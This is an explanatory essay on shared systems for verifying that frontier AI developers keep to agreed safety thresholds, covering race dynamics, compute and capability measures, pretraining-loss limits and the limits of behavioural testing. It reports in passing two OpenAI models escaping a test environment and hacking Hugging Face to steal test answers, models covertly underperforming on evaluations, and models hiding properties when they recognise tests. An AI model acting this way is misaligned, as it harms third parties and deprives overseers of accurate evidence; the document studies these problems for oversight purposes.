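# Shared systems for verifying that AI developers meet agreed safety thresholds

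## Why developers' own assurances are not enough

A shared verification system for artificial intelligence (AI) lets AI companies, governments and the public check whether frontier developers keep to limits they have agreed on. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The agreed limits, called thresholds, are stated levels of capability, risk, computing power or some other measure at which a developer must stop, add safeguards or seek approval.

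Competition makes such limits hard to keep. Suppose two companies agree to hold back a dangerous capability until safeguards are ready. One spends six months on the safeguards, while the other announces the same policy but keeps developing the capability in private. The honest company loses half a year, and the capability arrives anyway. If both companies can foresee this, neither has much reason to hold back, even if each would prefer that both did. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described the same problem in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, but warned that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

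### The argument and the objections to it

The case for shared verification has four steps, each of which has critics. Some risks from AI fall on everyone, not only on the company that creates them. Restraint puts the company that practises it at a disadvantage. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is practising it. So restraint will last only if companies can show that they are complying.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies a standard economic argument about risk to AI. A company pays for harm to its customers through lost sales and lawsuits, but it often pays little or nothing for harm to bystanders, so it spends too little on preventing that harm. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they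 were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Other industries also sell products that can hurt bystanders, and rival companies in them do not inspect each other. Drug companies, for example, gain a lot from being early to market, yet they do not compete by cutting safety. Askell and her co-authors discuss this case and argue that regulation, liability and reputation already make drug companies pay for their failures. They doubt that these forces are strong enough for AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is and its developer may not be able to either. A large enough disaster would also cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. This argument is convincing for catastrophes, where a lawsuit comes too late to matter, but much less so for ordinary defects, which do not require an international inspection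 system.

OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites as evidence of competitive pressure. But being first is not always an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that a race to the bottom is less likely when the first-mover advantage is weak. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

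In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's view that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that it makes sense for a single lab to stop, and that one lab stopping makes it easier for the next. Mowshowitz did not agree, but was "a lot less confident" about that than two weeks earlier.

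In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when self-interest alone could be enough. They model two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (a flat-out race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between those extremes. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

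Start both firms level with safety. If they race, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$. If they advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$, but there is no risk. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate. To take made-up numbers, if racing raised profits by 20 percent a year and safety moved at half the top speed, the break-even risk would be 10 percent a year.

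This is only what the firms would prefer jointly. Whether each would stick to it depends on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm gains by abandoning alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and a firm's best move depends on what it expects from the other, so a reason to trust its rival matters a great deal. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. So Irving could be right, provided that the people running the companies believe that the risk is high and that the harm would reach their own business.

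Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the race was short and simplified, the players risked only their own payoffs, and the main findings came from exploratory analysis.

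Outsiders also have trouble checking developers' assurances. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares a parent checking that a child has brushed its teeth with a state checking on a nuclear-armed enemy. Parents need no special tools, because brushing is easy to observe. AI is closer to the nuclear case because companies and states both have reasons to keep their work secret. Even seeing a data centre reveals little, since beneficial and harmful models can be trained on the same hardware. A sincere assurance can also be wrong. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing.

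Publishing all findings would not remove the need to trust developers, because rivals could not observe whether a lab had published everything. It would also make dangerous capabilities available to everyone. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs that all release their capability findings at once slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can gain a private lead. But this result depends on an ideal form of openness, in which rivals know that nothing has been held back.

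In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. When firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before release, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before the other responds. The problem gets worse as the delay gets longer.

The conclusion that restraint will last *only* if compliance can be shown is too strong. States have shown mutual restraint over some weapons, including neutron bombs, without any formal agreement, and the high-risk equilibrium above can hold without inspectors as long as each firm can see the other's progress. It is more defensible to say that verification lets restraint hold in situations where it would otherwise collapse.

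Verification does not produce restraint by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the Accord's audits can reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but they do not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much it puts into research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers the possibility that showing all competitors each other's exact positions near the end of a race could set off a final sprint.

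### What verification is

Suppose a developer claims that its new model's ability to break into computer systems unaided is below an agreed limit. Verification means giving another party good evidence that this claim is true. It differs from several activities that people often mention alongside it.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Here the developer gives the model a series of hacking tasks and records a score. The score is evidence, but a rival cannot tell whether the developer tested the right model or made a serious effort to bring out its abilities.

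*Transparency* means making information available to others. The developer might publish the score and describe the test, which helps, but readers still have to take the developer's word for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot settle such questions, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret.

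An *attestation* is a signed statement, usually produced by hardware, that particular software ran on a particular machine. It could show the rival that the agreed test program ran on the agreed model file, but not that the test measured hacking ability well.

In an *audit*, an outside examiner compares the developer's claims and practices with a stated standard. The auditor might rerun the test, read the logs, interview staff and ask whether the developer has a stronger model internally. In *certification*, a recognised body declares, at the end of such a process, that the developer has met the standard. A certificate states a conclusion without the evidence behind it, and it can become outdated. Brundage and his co-authors warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

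Each of these can contribute to verification, but none guarantees it. Anyone designing a scheme that combines them has to answer five questions.

1. What exactly is the claim? "This model is below the limit" says nothing about other models. One of the two that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
2. Who checks? It could be a government, a rival, an international body or a private auditor. An auditor whom the developer pays has a conflict of interest to manage.
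3. What may the checker see? Outside evaluators have generally been able to put questions to a model and read its answers, without access to its internals or training data. The checker may have secrets too: a test of knowledge about biological weapons can itself contain dangerous knowledge.
4. Who learns the result? Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards and in some cases regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.
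5. What happens after a failure? Anthropic notes that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A national regulator can impose penalties. Between countries there is no higher authority, and arms control agreements have mostly relied on the threat that others will respond in kind.

### Where the idea came from

The current discussion goes back to a workshop in April 2019 and the report that followed a year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The report observed that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but these were not binding and outsiders could not check them. It proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments to judge how likely they are to be true. A figure for the computing power behind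 a project could meet this standard, but "We will act in society's interests" does not.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compared AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not because of its advertising. The report recommended ten steps towards something similar for AI, including research into third-party audits, sharing information about incidents and secure hardware. Most of it concerned everyday matters such as privacy and fairness, but it also asked how a developer could verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners". It cautioned that verification would not be sufficient, because some important claims cannot be verified and someone still has to give companies a reason to behave well.

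*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this broad programme into a specific design. (Chinchilla was an AI model from DeepMind.) A developer, the "Prover", trains a model, and a "Verifier" wants to know whether the training broke an agreed rule. Shavit assumes that the developer will cheat if it can still appear compliant. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the record accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track who owns the chips. The same system could check compliance with rules about computing power, training data or scores on agreed tests, without making the developer disclose the model.

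Shavit called this a high-level design and listed the unsolved problems it depended on. The design covers only large training runs on specialised data-centre chips, so it is useful only while the most dangerous models come from such runs. It does nothing to stop a model from spreading once the model exists.

### The employees' letter

This was a specialist subject for some years. It reached a much wider public on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. The signatories wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone,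 and asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require.

Frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI, though they did not ask anyone to slow down now. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,224 when thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the number kept rising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early tally found 546 signatures from Anthropic, about 10 percent of its staff, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and DeepMind.

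OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help build the tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories agreed on less than a reader might infer from the numbers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights several of their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped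 in.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement far too soft. Soares found its opening line, that a better future is "not guaranteed", a strange way to describe a dispute among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is nearer 2 percent or above 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close at once. Soares also saw little use in "security measures" and "oversight" once recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors) was properly under way, and wanted the text to mention an option to stop. Even so, Soares called the statement progress and the request "pretty decent". Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that many people would not have signed a text with the word "stop" in it, which seems likely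 given what Sawyer and Schulman wrote.

Other critics objected to the whole idea. Some warned that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead, and others feared that an American slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* had already described Anthropic's similar proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

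Support still grew. On 4 September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to coordinate. They considered coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Later that month Amodei argued publicly for pacing frontier AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The employees' statement had not specified what form any intervention should take, or therefore what a developer would have to prove.

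## What the thresholds measure and what a passed test shows

A threshold has to be set on something that a developer can measure and someone else can check. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's scores on capability tests, an index combining many such scores, the model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training), and the share of AI research that AI itself performs. These measures differ in what they miss, how easily companies can compare their figures, and how much a published figure would help a competitor. Computing power is probably the easiest to check, but it is a very indirect measure of danger.

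### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One way to calculate it is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the time they spend working. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, performs $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days. Another way is to use the size of the model and its training text. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore also takes about $10^{26}$ operations. An inspector with both sets of records can check one result against the other.

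A computing operation is much the same at every company, so compute figures are easy to compare. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

The best-known threshold is $10^{26}$ operations. It appeared in a US executive order in October 2023, when no known model had reached it, and state laws have since adopted it. It was meant to cover the next generation of models and exempt all others.

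Three years later, many leading models fall below the line. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many were far below the line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. So even this measure can be checked only by someone who can see the company's records.

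The reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs $10^{26}$ operations today and the trend continues, then after $t$ years it needs

$$C(t)=\frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}$$

If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.7\times10^{25}$ after one year and $2.8\times10^{24}$ after two. A developer that stays just under a threshold of $10^{26}$ a year from now could therefore build a model that would take about $6\times10^{26}$ operations today. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then catch more and more small developers and harmless models.

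Limits on training compute also don't cover what happens after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to inference-time reasoning, in which a model uses more computing power on each answer. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's pretraining results improved sharply in 2026, which undercuts that suggestion, but the warning about reasoning remains valid.

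A compute figure can be valuable to rivals because, combined with a model's test scores, it shows how efficient the developer's methods are. Kaplan's disclosure revealed some of this information, since competitors now know that they can reach the frontier with less than $10^{26}$ operations. An inspector could avoid part of the problem by confirming only whether a model is above or below a compute threshold.

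Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, since researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. That is a better argument for limiting a company's total research compute than for limiting the size of any one model.

### Capability tests

Developers can also test directly for the abilities that worry them. Many state in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, evaluators can have novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

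Such trials come close to measuring what matters, but they are slow and usually small. Suppose 4 out of 40 people succeed on their own and 6 out of 40 succeed with the model. The difference could easily be luck, so the two sides would be left arguing about whether the model had crossed a threshold set at "meaningful help".

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are far cheaper to run, but they become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. Beyond that point, better models no longer get better scores, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

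METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This scale has no built-in maximum, but measuring more capable models requires longer tasks and people to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A limit on those abilities would need a test that remains hard enough as models improve.

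Two companies can compare results if they run the same test under the same conditions, including a similar effort to bring out what the model can do. Rivals can learn from a score that a capability exists, but little about how to build it. Most developers already publish many scores for the models they release, and the sensitive scores are those for unreleased models.

### Composite indices

An index combines many tests into one number, so it can keep rising after individual tests have hit their ceiling. The research group Epoch AI maintains the most widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts students and exam questions on the same scale. In the standard form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

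$$s_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. A computer fits all these numbers at once to the scores that exist. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, this makes it possible to estimate a model's position from any subset of the tests, so two models need not have taken the same ones.

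Companies can compare results only if they use the same version. Anthropic built its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, as the companion note *Epoch AI* points out.

An index is also hard to turn into a limit because its scores are imprecise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch estimates that the frontier trend is 16.6 points a year, so that range covers about five months of progress. A developer whose model scored just over a limit could plausibly say it was under.

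The index is better for tracking how fast AI is improving than for measuring danger. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years of its data as in the two years before. The change came in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The index is a crude measure of danger because a model with an ordinary overall score could still be unusually good at designing pathogens. Competitors can tell from an unreleased model's score how far ahead its developer is, but not how the developer got there.

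### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

Developers train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures performance after the first stage, on text the model has not seen before:

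$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, which is why people also call the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

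Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers use this number as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress and predict text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, a falling loss would give warning of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

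Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, which put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to the published data, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

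The proposal was for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would not cross the limit until they had reached the milestone, and would then agree on the next pair. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written-out reasoning for signs of trouble. Each limit is tied to a milestone because Pachocki expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as models improve.

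This was a sketch, and OpenAI staff said so when people began to criticize it. It didn't set an exact limit or say who would rule on disputes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki had already raised: the figures are hard to compare between labs, they have no clear link to tests that someone could act on, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

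#### Can companies compare their losses?

Raw loss-per-token figures are misleading because companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 90 on it. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on raw loss per token would make its models look much closer to the threshold. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes this particular distortion.

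The choice of text also matters. OpenAI used a private sample of its own computer code, so other companies cannot test their models on it. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that newer models might do well on it simply because they train on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted that this explained the recent acceleration but noted that the sample was small. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. That body would have to keep the text out of the companies' training data, or the loss would partly measure memorization.

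Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI even included an unreleased internal model.

#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The shapes of the two curves can be compared, but the curves cannot show which company is ahead because each lab used its own data and units.

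Kaplan saw advantages in using loss as the measure. A lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a low loss generally means that the model has at least a certain level of ability. But a safety limit needs an upper limit on ability, which loss does not provide. Kaplan then described three drawbacks.

The most important is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses against scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, in figures that Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

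| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Models with almost the same loss can have very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

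Kaplan's next objection was that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues agree that this is possible. They conclude that a limit would need either good faith from developers or competent auditors who can examine the training methods and data, and add that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

The last drawback is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and the rules for rewarding them) and that there is evidence flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

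Kaplan countered with a proposal to track three measures alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the model's ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the labs would check the figures. The measures could also support Amodei's proposal that a lab wait a set period after training a model that could advance the frontier before using it to develop even stronger AI.

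#### How much would a loss limit achieve?

Kaplan's examples show that large gains can happen without any change in loss, but they are all from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between must have come from later stages. That changed in 2026, so a limit on loss would restrict much more of today's progress than it would have before.

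Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose underlying pretrained models are freely available, and measured their losses in a way that does not depend on how they split text into tokens. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52 percent of the usual pace (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent) would remain even if pretraining stopped improving. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which somewhat eases Ord's concern.

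This suggests that a loss limit could at best halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because companies under a limit would move staff and computing power into the later stages of training, and the developers of these models had no such reason to. Ivanov was also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

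They also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. Someone could steal those methods, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and preferred to limit the computing power available for research.

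Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would gain time and establish a standard that companies could improve. Their support seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the loss limit as sufficient. Kaplan's additions fill the largest gap, but each is harder to measure than loss.

### The share of AI research done by AI

Most of the measures so far track how capable models are. Kaplan's third addition is closer to what worried the employees who signed the July statement, which was the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, was an early attempt to measure this automation publicly. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems, and how the company divides its computing power.

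Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude led, rather than collaborated on with people. Leading includes, for example, deciding which direction the research should take. By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February.

Despite its striking growth, the number would make a poor threshold as it stands. Claude did the work and Anthropic's models also rated it, so the same blind spot could affect both the work and the rating. Another company with a different model and a different definition of "leading" might get 10 percent or 50 percent for the same work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would help keep its reporting honest, but companies would still need a common definition.

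AI's share of the work is also an imperfect measure of how much AI speeds up research. When AI makes some tasks much easier, people do more of those tasks and spend their own time on others, as a reader of Redwood Research's blog also described. AI's share could therefore rise a lot while research speeds up only a little. Research could also speed up a lot while AI's share stays small, if AI does the part of the work that had been holding up everything else.

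The speed of AI progress is hard to derive from staff productivity. Anthropic estimated earlier in 2026 that AI would have to boost its staff's productivity by roughly ten times as much as it then did to double overall progress. If the observed boost was fourfold, this implied that people would need to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guessed that about five times as fast would be enough, about an eighth of what Anthropic's estimate implied.

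METR tried to measure the acceleration more directly, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Globaia, summarising the findings, reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, also with substantial uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

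Those figures are more useful than a share of the work, but outsiders cannot retrace how METR reached them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This measure seems to reveal more to rivals than any of the others, because evidence that AI is speeding up research tends to show which research it is speeding up, and how.

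### What a passed test shows

When a model scores below an agreed capability limit, it is unclear how much the result shows about what the model can do or would do. This is true even if the companies agree on the test and attestation proves that the right model took it.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that a passed test shows much less about the most serious risks than regulators assume.

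1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the first steps towards a loss of human control, and that its most dangerous capabilities stay within bounds.
2. The evidence that developers provide comes mostly from behavioural tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Both record only what the model does.
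3. A model that hides a property during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Some models can tell a test from real use, so this is a practical concern.
5. Evidence from inside the model could help to separate the two cases, but independent evaluators do not routinely get the access they would need.

A clean record therefore cannot establish that the hidden property is absent. A claim that it is absent may still be true, but Seth and Sankarapu call such a claim "fragile", meaning that an independent party cannot reproduce the check or that the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

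Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents seemed to presume with the access that evaluators usually had. The two did not fully match in any of the seven cases they examined most closely. Singapore's testing scheme came closest, because ordinary tests can settle many of its claims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement, particularly about what access evaluators should expect.

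Seth and Sankarapu's argument is narrower than its title suggests. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims about bias, robustness and specific, limited abilities. Tests are also good at showing that a capability is present, as when a model breaks into a well-defended computer system. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the model might lack the ability, the testers might not have brought it out, or the model might not have tried. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models can covertly underperform.

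The best reply is that verification requires good evidence, not proof, and that hiding something perfectly is difficult. The third premise holds in full only for a model that recognises every relevant test and never slips. Suppose evaluators start with a 10 percent suspicion that a model has some hidden property, and believe that their tests would expose it 60 percent of the time. After a clean result, the probability falls to

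$$\frac{0.10\times0.40}{0.10\times0.40+0.90}\approx 4\ \text{percent}$$

If the tests would never expose a model that is hiding something, the probability stays at 10 percent. The disagreement is therefore about how often the tests would expose such a model. Testers can make this more likely by using varied, realistic tests, or by training the model further to try to bring out abilities it does not show.

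This reply is a good answer to the claim that passed tests are worthless. It is a weaker defence of relying on them, because nobody has a dependable figure to replace the 60 percent, and the true figure is probably falling. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. Long tasks add to the problem, since small errors can build up over many steps and a short test may end before they cause a failure.

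Examining a model's internals can avoid some of these problems. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals clearly outperformed one that had no access to the data. Other researchers used linear probes, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal signals. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

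Those rates are impressive, but most alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, 100,000 answers would contain 100 deceptive ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The researchers also knew what kind of deception they were looking for. Seth and Sankarapu say that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

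They therefore make the modest recommendations that laws should limit reliance on behavioural evidence, and that companies' existing voluntary arrangements with outside testers should include some internal evidence, such as probe results and comparisons of a model before and after training. This would require companies to let outsiders work with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and its internal signals, which are among the things companies guard most closely.

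## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Evaluators need to see material that companies keep secret if they are to go beyond behavioural tests. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR read confidential versions of its risk reports, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Amodei had called such access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this description and rejects it.

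### Degrees of access

Outside evaluators with the least access have only what any customer has. They open an account, give the model questions or tasks, and record its responses. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information. Evaluators with only this access can discover that a released model will help with something dangerous, but they cannot see models that a company uses only internally or find out whether the company softened or withheld its own bad results.

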